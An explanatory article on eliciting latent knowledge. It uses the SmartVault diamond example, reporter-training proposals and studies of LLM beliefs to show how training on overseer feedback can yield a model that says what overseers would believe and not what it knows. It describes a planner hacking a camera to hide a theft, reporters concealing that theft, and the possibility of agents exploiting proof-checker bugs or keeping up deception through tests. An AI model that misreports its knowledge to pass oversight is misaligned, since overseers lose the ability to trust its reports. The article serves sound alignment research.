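# Telling a model's own beliefs from its predictions of what overseers expect

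## Why an honest answer and an expected answer look the same in training

Eliciting latent knowledge is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. A model can work out things about the world that the people training it cannot observe. Researchers call this its latent knowledge, and the problem is how to train the model to report it when asked. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, though they credit other researchers with raising similar ones over the previous decade.

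The difficulty starts with how models are usually trained to give good answers. The model answers a question, and an overseer, who may be a person, a group of people or another model standing in for them, scores the answer. Whether the answer is true affects the score only through the overseer's opinion of whether it is true. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. The best-known version of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

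Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, put that dependence into a formula. Take a yes-or-no question, and let an answer earn the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives it. The model's incentive to tell the truth is then

log p(true) − log p(false),

where p(true) is the judge's probability for the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p(false) is the judge's probability for the false answer after the model has argued for that one instead. If the judge would believe a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29, and truth pays slightly better. Now take the arguments away and let the judge score answers by prior opinion alone. The incentive shrinks to the judge's own log-odds on the truth. A judge who gives the true answer a 30% chance produces an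 incentive of about −0.85, and training pushes the model towards the falsehood.

### The diamond in the SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment about the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. It has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate well, so an AI operates it. The AI contains a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to predict their judgments. A search procedure then uses both models to evaluate many action sequences and carries out the one predicted to look best.

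A film that shows the diamond in place usually means the diamond is safe, but the search may find a sequence of actions that ends with the diamond gone and the camera hacked to show it still there. People approve this plan because the predicted film looks perfect. But the predictor could get that film right only by computing, somewhere inside, that someone would tamper with the camera. Otherwise it would have predicted an empty pedestal. So the system already contains the information about the tampering, but the people judging the plan don't have it. They could install more cameras, but a better planner can fool more cameras, and Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work however capable the planner became.

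To ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the developers add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language. Training the reporter requires questions whose answers people know. A sensible plan is to have a weak AI run the vault, one so clumsy that people can see every theft and every attempt at tampering. The developers then hope that a reporter that does well on these easy cases will also answer correctly in the hard ones.

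Two quite different reporters would get full marks in that training.

The *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. For example, the predictor might track what is at every point in space, while people use descriptions such as "inside the vault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and looks up which description covers it.

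The *human simulator* uses only the part of the predictor's picture that an overseer would also have, the film and the list of actions, and predicts what the overseer would conclude from it. In Christiano and colleagues' terms, the direct translator gives the answer a person *should* believe, while the human simulator gives the answer a person *would* believe.

Their answers to the question about the diamond compare as follows.

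| What happened | Can the overseer tell? | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Yes | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| No theft | No, the actions are too complicated to follow | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Theft | Yes | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Theft | No, someone has hacked the camera | Diamond | **No** | **Yes** |

The only disagreement is over the hidden theft. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions to the problem, describes the same pair of worlds: the diamond is safe in one and stolen behind a hacked camera in the other, the footage is identical, and so the human simulator has to give the same answer in both. (The table assumes an overseer who trusts a clear picture. Overseers can also err in the other direction, say when a fault blanks the camera while the diamond sits there untouched, and the human simulator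 would then report a theft that never happened. That is a nuisance, but the search has no reason to seek out plans that look like thefts.)

Training on the hidden theft would separate the two reporters, but the example is constructed so that nobody can label it correctly. Without that example, both reporters get exactly the same score, so the data cannot determine which one training will produce. That depends on which kind of solution the training procedure favours, and researchers have tried to influence the outcome by adding penalties on the reporter. If training produces the human simulator, the developers still have a search that rewards plans for fooling people, and the reporter reports that nothing is wrong.

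### Mistakes in the labels

At best, the direct translator scores as well as the human simulator, and it scores worse when the labels contain human mistakes. Suppose the training set holds 10,000 films, and in 20 of them a thief swapped the diamond for a fake so convincing that the person labelling the film wrote "yes, still there". The direct translator answers "no" on those 20 and is marked wrong, while the human simulator answers "yes" and is marked right. Training therefore favours the human simulator, because people produced the labels and a model of people predicts them most accurately.

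Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator only if they follow a pattern, because neither reporter can predict random ones. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. When the evaluator makes mistakes that a model could learn to predict, every "robustly capable" model becomes an evaluation simulator, their broader term for the human simulator that also covers non-human evaluators. A robustly capable model finds the highest-scoring behaviour under every possible change to its environment. No real model does that, so the theorem is best read as describing where increasingly competent training on flawed labels would lead. They also proved that flawless feedback in training does not guarantee honesty.

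Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to teach the honest reporter, a labelling error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable, while a billion examples would require a rate of roughly one in a billion. They suggest that developers could penalise an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than an alternative, have an AI critic point out how a label might be wrong, or recheck the few examples that most influence the reporter. Overall, they worried less about bad labels than about honest and expected answers scoring equally well in training. But their optimism depends partly on the critic, which can raise the right doubts only by reporting things the overseer missed.

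### Honest answers and true answers

So far "honest" and "correct" have gone together, and they need separating. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the world. They call it honest if it is the model's own best guess. In symbols, the answer y to a question about some quantity Y is honest when

Pr(Y = y | what the model observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the model observes)

for every other possible value ŷ, with the probabilities taken from the model's own picture of the world. (Whether today's models have beliefs definite enough for such a formula is a disputed matter.)

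An honest answer can be false. Suppose a model answers questions about the weather using a station's instruments. The wind gauge has jammed at zero, and nothing in the model's information suggests a fault. If someone asks about the wind during a gale, the model's honest answer is "no wind", because that is its best guess.

A model can also give a true answer for the wrong reason. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor concludes that a robber will take the diamond and leave the hacked camera showing it in place, but the robber fails and the diamond never leaves its pedestal. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the human simulator predicts from the footage that an overseer would say "yes", so it answers "yes". A test that only marks answers right or wrong would count this as a success, even though the answer contradicts the predictor's conclusion.

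It is more reasonable to demand honesty from a model than truth, since it can always give its best guess, even when that guess is wrong. But honesty is harder to observe. By the definition above, the human simulator's answers are honest whenever the overseer's conclusion matches the system's own best guess, as it does in three of the table's four rows. Friedl and colleagues call a model honest only if all its answers are honest under every change of circumstances, so a long run of honest answers to easy questions is weak evidence that it will answer hard ones honestly. They also prove that the best guess of a capable enough model with enough information is always correct, so its honest answers are also its true ones. This makes it appealing to simply reward true answers, which works where somebody can tell which answers are true.

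### Better feedback

An overseer may have the same data as an AI and still not understand it. The problem is therefore not always a missing camera, as the SmartVault might suggest. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its laser range readings to a person on the ground. The person receives all the numbers the drone's AI receives but can't interpret them, while the AI uses them to work out the shape and distance of nearby objects. More data would not help the person understand the readings.

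*Scalable oversight* refers to attempts to close such gaps by helping overseers give accurate feedback on work they could not judge unaided. The help usually comes from other models, which might point out flaws or argue the opposing case. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that people use the term both for training methods that make honesty the model's best policy and for checks that catch a false answer when the model gives it. In the table, scalable oversight moves cases from "the overseer cannot tell" to "the overseer can tell", which leaves fewer cases in which the human simulator can mislead anyone.

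AI assistants can improve an overseer's feedback, but the score still comes from what the overseer concludes. A reporter that predicts the conclusions of a well-advised overseer will do as well in training as one that reports the model's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues granted, for the sake of argument, that such assistants would work exactly as intended, and still expected part of the problem to remain. Automatic training may pick up some kinds of knowledge with far less effort than people need to understand them, even with help. They compare a future system that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second could easily take far more resources to train.

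### Where a machine can check the answer

Models already produce mathematics that their judges can't follow. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers of AI-generated mathematics. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, made with the company's model Claude. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember it as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest thing human minds do. The proof was 17 million lines of code with no explanatory paper, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, called it almost unreadable by humans.

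Mathematicians know that it is correct all the same. The code is in Lean, a language for writing what mathematicians call formal proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof is one that somebody, in practice a computer, has checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared a day after the proof and certified four things:

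- The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one. It comes from Mathlib, a library that experts had already vetted.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people had found by running it.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several independent proof checkers accept the proof.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains why one checker is not enough. Any program may have a bug, and during 2026 some people began to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit a bug in Lean to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to, but wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

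None of this requires anyone to ask what Claude believed. A proof written only to look convincing to mathematicians would have failed, because the check doesn't depend on their impressions.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks fine but is trivially false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It also reports that around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that the code did. Reading a statement is normally far easier than following a proof, but not always. The formal statement of one recent result, the classification of finite simple groups, rests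 on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

Checking a proof is enough for an overseer who needs to know whether an answer is true, even if nobody understands the proof. Some object that such a proof is hardly worth having, and De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and deny that it is a proof at all. They may be right about what mathematics is for, but the overseer only needs to know whether the answer is true.

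Most questions people want to ask a model have no such checker, including the one about the diamond. Friedl and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which a model learns to tell correct code from faulty code using an engineer's labels. On ordinary bugs, "is this code correct?" and "what would the engineer say?" have the same answer. The answers differ when someone has written the code to hide a fault too subtle for the engineer to find, and the engineer's opinion is the only feedback available in those cases.

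## How one could tell what a model believes

Testing whether a model is honest requires a way to find out its best guess other than asking for it. Some philosophers doubt that a model has a best guess. A language model computes which words are likely to come next, and it might produce "the diamond is safe" without holding any view about the diamond.

Economists infer people's beliefs from bets. When someone can choose between a dollar if it rains tomorrow and a dollar if it snows, their choice shows which they think is more likely. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argued that this method would not work for language models, which can't receive the dollar, may not want it, and at the time did little except write text. But researchers can read and alter every number inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore proposed looking for beliefs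 in the activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes an input, and set four conditions that an internal state should meet before anyone calls it a belief.

The state should be *accurate* on questions the model ought to get right. A state that marks "Paris is the capital of France" as false can't help explain why the model is good at geography. This test works only on questions with settled answers, which excludes many interesting ones, such as whether string theory is correct.

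A model's beliefs should be coherent. If the model is confident that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should be equally confident that the dog is to the left of the cup. Researchers can check this without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the model shouldn't consider both "even" and "odd" likely.

*Uniformity* means the model marks truth in the same way whatever the subject. If one pattern of activations marked true sentences about cities and an unrelated pattern marked true sentences about numbers, neither would help people read the model's opinion on a third subject. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this condition on practical grounds, since a model that marked truth differently for every subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but people would struggle to find them.

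Finally, the model has to *use* the state in producing its output. Suppose it is raining and a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. It picks the umbrella. A researcher then edits the activations so that the model represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now picks the newspaper, it was relying on that state.

A model can meet each of the four conditions to a greater or lesser degree, and early probes (small classifiers that read a property such as truth from activations) did poorly on some of them. The more important problem here is that an internal state that tracks whether an overseer would believe a sentence could largely meet all four. It is accurate on settled questions, because overseers are right about those. It is roughly as coherent as overseers are, it can cover every subject, and a human simulator certainly uses it. Herrmann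 and Levinstein list "believed by most Westerners" among the properties that coherence alone can't separate from truth. The use condition could separate truth from what overseers believe, but only if the model relies on the truth somewhere that an overseer's opinion would not work as well.

### Doubts about whether there is anything to find

Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) is the best-known statement of the sceptical view. It argues that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan denied that this was a reductive claim about whole systems such as chatbots, but still thought it misleading to speak of the beliefs of something completely passive. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that if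 models have any beliefs, they are about statistical correlations between tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model earns the reward. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, and humans came to track the truth some of the time because it helped them do that. Predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook may likewise be easier with a correct picture of chemistry. So the training objective alone doesn't rule out that models have beliefs, though the comparison doesn't prove that they do.

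Other doubts come from how easily models change their answers. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, pressed eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 on five facts, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is not flat. They used social pressure and general scepticism rather than evidence against the facts. In some conversations they got a model to agree that they were friends, that friends trust each other, and that Barcelona is therefore the capital of Spain. The newer models held out longer, but the researchers still got models to reverse or suspend each kind of commitment.

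Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, warn against reading too much into failures of this sort. Models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks, which is a problem with how they perceive the word more than with how they count. The Barcelona conversations also have an obvious alternative explanation. A model that has learned to please people will say what a pushy friend wants to hear, so its answers don't settle what it believes.

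Even if a model has definite degrees of confidence, they might be hard to measure. One common method is to ask the same question a hundred times and count the answers. But Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that the count depends on "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is. A user can make the model look nearly certain by lowering it. They also discuss a worry from earlier research that a model could give well-calibrated probabilities (events it calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time) merely by imitating a well-calibrated person.

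A model that contradicts itself across two conversations may be lying, playing a role, or holding different beliefs in each. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to convince it otherwise. They concluded that the instruction had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. When they gave it less plausible roles, such as a secret agent guarding a vault under the White House, telling it that it could stop role-playing almost always made it drop the role.

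Grzankowski and colleagues take the modest position that people may attribute undemanding mental states such as beliefs to models unless there is good reason not to, but should be much more careful about attributing consciousness. Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that supposing so helps people predict its behaviour. This definition at least lets experiments address the question.

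### Inferring a belief from a choice

Smith and colleagues describe belief, desire and action as a triangle in which an observer who knows two can guess the third. A hungry dog that heads for the kitchen probably expects food there. A language model's desires are unclear as well as its beliefs. If it recommends treating a patient, it may think the disease is likely, or it may think the disease is unlikely but that missing it would be terrible.

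Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test that doesn't require knowing what the model wants. They show a model a patient's details and ask for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation they show it the same details and ask it to act: diagnose the disease, rule it out, or defer. The researchers know who was actually ill. They then ask whether the action helps to predict illness once they have taken the stated probability into account. If the stated figure is the belief behind the model's choices, it shouldn't:

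action ⊥ true state | stated probability,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Patients with the same stated probability may get different treatment, through chance or indecision, but the differences shouldn't line up with who is ill. If they do, the model knows more than it said.

Suppose a model says "30%" for each of 300 patients, but for 100 of them it acts as if the figure were 70%.

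| Model's action | Stated probability | Patients | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses the disease | 30% | 100 | 70 |
| Rules it out | 30% | 200 | 20 |
| All patients | 30% | 300 | 90 |

Exactly 30% of the patients are ill, so predicting 30% for every patient would pass a calibration check. But the action separates a group in which 70% are ill from one in which 10% are. Predicting 30% for everyone gives a mean squared error of 0.21. Using the action to predict 70% or 10% instead reduces the error to 0.13, or by 38%.

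The example depends on the model treating patients differently after giving them the same number. If it said "30%" whenever it thought 70%, and diagnosed all of those patients, its diagnoses would reveal nothing beyond the stated number, and the test would not detect the misreporting. Because the test assumes nothing about what the model wants, it could not rule out that the model really thinks 30% and strongly prefers not to miss a case.

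Yamin and colleagues also require that choices shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. They ran both tests on GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, using cases of heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In all 16 pairings of model and condition, the action carried some information about the true state beyond the stated probability. Adding the action reduced prediction error by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5 or 6% for the others. Choices moved clearly in the right direction in nine pairings and clearly violated the requirement in one. The stated probabilities were imperfect, then, but not far off for the stronger models.

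### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat any single answer, including a stated probability, as a noisy sign of an underlying belief. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

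Models were asked for 16 responses to each case. Three were reports of likelihood: a number, a choice among five ranges, and a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient, and the rest came with instructions about when to act. A model might be told that it should screen if the probability of illness is at least 33.3%, that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one if not. These three instructions are equivalent for anyone who only wants the best average result.

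Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. For each kind of decision they fitted

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z, with β > 0,

so that a higher z always makes action more likely. α and β are the same for every case, while z varies from case to case. The numerical report fixes the scale, since the stated probability must equal z on average. To test the fit, they estimated z for new cases from the three reports alone and predicted the 13 decisions, and then did the reverse.

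With the most capable models, the predictions put two cases with different responses in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. For the best models, the simplest measurement, a single stated probability, achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from fitting z to all the other responses.

The nine models were DeepSeek V3.2, three sizes of Gemma 3, GLM-5, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, and the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6. In the weaker models, z was a much worse predictor of behaviour, and stated probabilities were a poorer guide to z. The weaker models were also sensitive to wording, and often needed a higher probability before acting when the same decision was presented as a bet. These effects were largely absent in the strongest models.

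Giving the payoffs partly fixes the weakness in the earlier test. An evaluator can offer the bet that wins two points or loses one to the model that says "30%" whenever it thinks 70%. The bet loses 0.1 points on average if the probability is 30%, and gains 1.1 if it is 70%. If the model is trying to win points as instructed, accepting the bet contradicts its report of 30%.

A belief may also be more a property of one run than of the model itself. When Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in the stated probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model happened to follow. This makes small failures in Yamin and colleagues' test harder to interpret. The test asks for the probability and the action in separate conversations, which gives two noisy readings of the same case, and two readings predict better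 than one even if the model isn't hiding anything.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), however, reports that models often describe their uncertainty accurately and then act as if mistakes had almost no consequences, even when the penalties are severe. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) found that a model's moves in a game with hidden information did not always match its stated beliefs. Smolin and Wilder tested only one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions, and they acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. For checking honesty, though, a number that reliably predicts what a model will do has most of what one would want from a belief.

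### When the model acts on expectations too

Smolin and Wilder interpret z as a belief about the patient's kidneys, but it could instead be the model's estimate of what overseers think about the kidneys. If training had taught a model to give the answers overseers expect in all 16 formats, a single number would still fit those answers. In the SmartVault, such a model would say that the diamond is safe, bet that it is safe, and decline to call the police. Its words and actions would agree, but it would not have reported what it knows. Yamin and colleagues say that their tests can't rule out deception by a sophisticated enough agent.

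A model's statements can agree with its actions without having much connection to the truth. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared how well a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would decline to answer a factual question and whether its answer was right. For Gemma 4 31B, confidence stated in words distinguished declined questions from answered ones 94% of the time, but right answers from wrong ones only 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

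Role-play gives a closer parallel. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures and began its answers with claims those figures would have believed, such as that the aether transmits light. With their most thorough training method, the model defended such claims 62% of the time when challenged and reasoned from them 70% of the time when answering follow-up questions. But according to a probe, the training had moved the claims only about an eighth of the way from false to true. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be tracking something other than belief, but the result is at least what one would expect of a model that can argue consistently from a view it doesn't hold.

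The best reply is that a model keeping up a pretence has to do so in every choice that matters. Knowledge is useful to a model only if it changes what the model does. A model that knows the diamond is gone, and benefits from knowing it, must at some point act differently from a model that thinks the diamond is safe, and that action is evidence that its reports don't provide. Smith and colleagues similarly say that the most convincing evidence of deceit is catching someone acting against their own assertions. They suggest studying models that write software or carry out tasks, since these have more opportunities to reveal deceit through their actions.

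This is a good reply to the worry about a model with secret purposes, provided those purposes come up often. If a model behaves as overseers expect in ten thousand small choices and departs from this once, a statistical test has very little to detect. The reply is weaker against a plain human simulator, which has no false story to maintain. It makes the same prediction in each new conversation, so it stays consistent without effort. Some knowledge may also never affect any choice the model makes. A model could recognise a subtle fault in an engineer's code, gain nothing from the fault, and never mention it.

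Yamin and colleagues' test also requires someone to know the true state. This is possible when the state is revealed later, as with a forecast or a vault that somebody eventually opens, but not when a theft stays hidden. Without that knowledge, overseers would have to recognise the revealing action. In the SmartVault, that action is hacking the camera, which they have already approved without noticing it.

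## Training a reporter, and why feedback alone cannot guarantee honesty

If a theft stays hidden, no later test of the model's behaviour will expose the false report, so it would be better for training to produce the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues published their report through the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works mainly on alignment theory. They spent most of it looking for a way to train a direct translator, and they organised the search as a game.

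A *builder* proposes a way of training the reporter. A *breaker* then describes a possible world in which the proposal fails, including how the predictor works, how the people who label the data reason, and what bad reporter the training would produce. The builder can reply that this scenario is inconsistent, or that training would produce the good reporter. If the reply fails, the builder has to propose a different method.

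The breaker's story only has to be possible, but it must end in a clear failure, in which the model understands the question and knows the right answer but gives a plainly wrong one. An example is a reporter that says the diamond is safe while the predictor uses the theft to predict the film. A dispute over whether a strawberry assembled atom by atom by a machine is "really" a strawberry wouldn't count as a clear failure.

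Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they feared that a method that worked for AI of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another. The standard also saves time, since two people can reject an idea on paper faster than anyone could run the experiment. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the game may miss methods that work because of some helpful structure in real models.

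### Labels from the person who did the tampering

The builder first proposes the baseline, which is to train the reporter on questions people can answer and hope that it answers the others honestly. To defeat it, the breaker supposes that the predictor reasons with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables with arrows showing which ones depend on which and probabilities attached. Inference means using the values of some variables to calculate how likely the possible values of the others are. People have a Bayes net too, with different variables in it. The direct translator calculates the people's variables from the predictor's. The human simulator puts the film and the actions into the people's net and does the inference there. Both match every label, so the breaker wins the round.

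Real models are all messier than this, but Christiano and colleagues argue that it would be odd for a method to work on messy predictors and fail on a tidy one, and that messiness probably makes honest reporting harder.

The builder's next idea is to take labels from someone who knows more than the people watching. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels the film. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and attacks through number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, checks them, finds nothing, and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator knows it isn't and labels the film accordingly, so a reporter that predicts the observer's conclusion is now penalized.

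The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, one who checks as many of the hundred weaknesses as the operator could have used. This reporter matches the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does, but it fails when the SmartVault's AI finds an attack that isn't among the hundred, perhaps one that relies on a fact about transistors that no person knows. The reporter trained on the new labels is still a human simulator, though a better-informed one that takes more compute to run. Labels from people with AI assistants have the same problem.

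### When the model has no concept of a diamond

Even if the builder could skip the labels and show people the predictor's own representation of the world, they might not find a diamond in it. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, or as something less familiar, none of its variables need correspond to "diamond", "robber" or "room". Christiano and colleagues call this an *ontology mismatch*, where an ontology is the set of concepts a person or model uses to represent the world. Finding the right correspondence between two ontologies is *ontology identification*.

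Atoms make an easy illustration, but "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers such a clean mismatch unlikely. It also describes an AI that forecasts society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual person believes. Its main concern is mismatches too messy for people to describe as a different set of concepts. It notes that researchers looking inside large language models recognised some of the structure but failed to recognise a lot of it. It leaves open whether ontology identification makes up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

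An AI can sometimes answer a question even if it doesn't share the concepts used to ask it. For example, an AI that represents the world as constantly changing fields may have no notion of "the same chair". But people use that notion to explain why a chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05, and the AI can tell whether the explanation holds. If someone swapped the chair for a replica at 7:05, it looks the same for a different reason, and "it's just the same chair" is wrong in any ontology. Other questions have no clearly correct answer. People who believe that bad air causes flu might ask whether there was bad air at a party where ten guests fell ill, and an AI that knows about viruses could not clearly say yes or no. Christiano and colleagues set such questions aside. They wanted answers only to questions that already have a clear meaning for the people asking, and hoped that this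 would be enough for safety.

A more serious objection is that a reporter can fit every label with a wrong translation, even if it never simulates anyone. Suppose the predictor has one variable for whether the diamond is on the pedestal and another for whether the pedestal's pressure plate registers the right weight. The two agree in every film that people can label, so a reporter that translates "the diamond is there" into the pressure-plate variable fits every label. It accurately reports what the predictor believes about the plate, but the question was about the diamond, and it will call the diamond safe after a thief replaces it with a stone of the same weight.

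More labels would help rule out variables that match the labels by accident. If a predictor had ten trillion yes-or-no variables that behaved like unrelated coin tosses, about nine of them would match any given list of 40 labels. With 60 labels, the chance that even one matched would be less than one in 100,000. But extra labels can't rule out the pressure plate, because its state matches the diamond's presence in every case that people can judge.

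Christiano and colleagues hoped that people could recognise the right correspondence by studying how the predictor reaches its predictions. They compared this to being given the program that runs our universe. Working out its rules by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but someone who could watch it run might match its parts to everyday objects much sooner, and be confident in the match. They admitted that they could not yet say how people would recognise the right correspondence, and without that the builder is back to searching for a reporter.

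### Penalties on the reporter

Since the labels can't separate the two reporters, the builder tries looking at how they work. Training normally searches for a reporter with few errors. The builder changes the goal to

errors on the labelled questions + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty matters. If both reporters make no errors, the one with the smaller penalty wins.

One natural approach is to penalise complexity. The human simulator has to contain a complete model of how a person thinks, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts. The dictionary is probably shorter for a small predictor, but it may have to grow with the predictor, while the model of a person stays the same size. Here is an invented example in which the human simulator always takes 50 million units to write down and the direct translator takes one unit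 for every thousand variables in the predictor.

| Variables in the predictor | Human simulator | Direct translator | Smaller penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50 million | 1 million | Direct translator |
| 10 billion | 50 million | 10 million | Direct translator |
| 50 billion | 50 million | 50 million | Tie |
| 1 trillion | 50 million | 1 billion | Human simulator |

The builder could train a separate reporter for each question, so that the dictionary needs only a few entries while the human simulator still needs a model of the whole person. If that makes the dictionary a hundred times shorter, the tie still occurs, but at 5 trillion variables instead of 50 billion. The dictionary needn't grow in a straight line either, because the breaker only needs it to become larger than the model of the person eventually. If it stayed smaller because large predictors happened to use concepts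 close to human ones, the penalty would work. Christiano and colleagues described a possible world in which the penalty fails, but they had no proof that it would fail in practice.

Penalising *computation time* looks better. The human simulator must reason through a person's whole understanding of the situation to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. In a predictor with ten trillion variables even looking things up may be slow, so the earlier counterexample could apply to this penalty too. But a human simulator that has to match very careful labellers also needs more computation, while the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work. The breaker therefore has to add the assumption that the reasoning in the training examples is fairly easy. Harder examples might not help. If the only hard example is an encrypted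 message, for instance, neither reporter can handle it, so it doesn't favour the direct translator. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats this counterexample as leaving much more hope than the others, because somebody might design a set of questions that are hard for the human simulator and easy for the direct translator.

The next penalty depends on when the predictor computes the variables that the reporter reads. The predictor computes the film last, because it must first work out what happens in the vault, so a reporter that depends on the film is suspicious. The builder penalizes the reporter for all the computation behind every variable it reads, plus its own. Suppose the predictor simulates events hour by hour, a thief takes the diamond in hour two behind a false screen, and the screen rips on camera in hour nine. The direct translator can answer using the simulation through hour two,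 while the human simulator needs the simulation through hour nine to determine whether a person would notice.

Sometimes, however, the predictor can tell what people will believe before it can tell what is true. Suppose a very competent thief tampers with the camera in hour one, and will take the diamond in hour two only if nobody can find out. After hour one the predictor doesn't know whether the theft will happen, but it knows that nobody will ever see evidence of one. A reporter that stops as soon as it knows either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can then answer "safe" immediately. In the training examples, people think the diamond is safe exactly when it is, so this shortcut causes no errors there, and if it ever saves time, the penalty favours it.

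Another proposal penalises reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. For example, if it looks for the diamond by comparing the predictor's 38th and 187th variables, it will produce nonsense when attached to a predictor that uses those variables for something else. The human simulator needs only the film and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents them in the same way. The breaker's answer is a human simulator that first checks whether it is attached to the expected predictor and deliberately outputs nonsense if it isn't, so it too works with only one predictor. It has to store a description of the predictor to make this check, but that description could be short even if the predictor is enormous, just as a few laws may describe a simulation of trillions of atoms.

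Finally, the builder can compare the reporter's answers across different situations. Suppose two attempts to tamper with the camera are almost identical, but one is clumsy enough for people to spot and the other is slightly better. A reporter that describes tampering in the first and denies it in the second is probably describing what people can see. To pass this check, a bad reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across a vast number of comparisons, and answering honestly might be easier. But the breaker can suppose that a bad reporter has learned to pass whatever consistency checks people can make. Christiano and colleagues suspected that such a strategy always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. They were less sure that it would take little computation, and called their argument far from watertight.

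All five penalties failed in the game, though several made it harder for the bad reporter to score well. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

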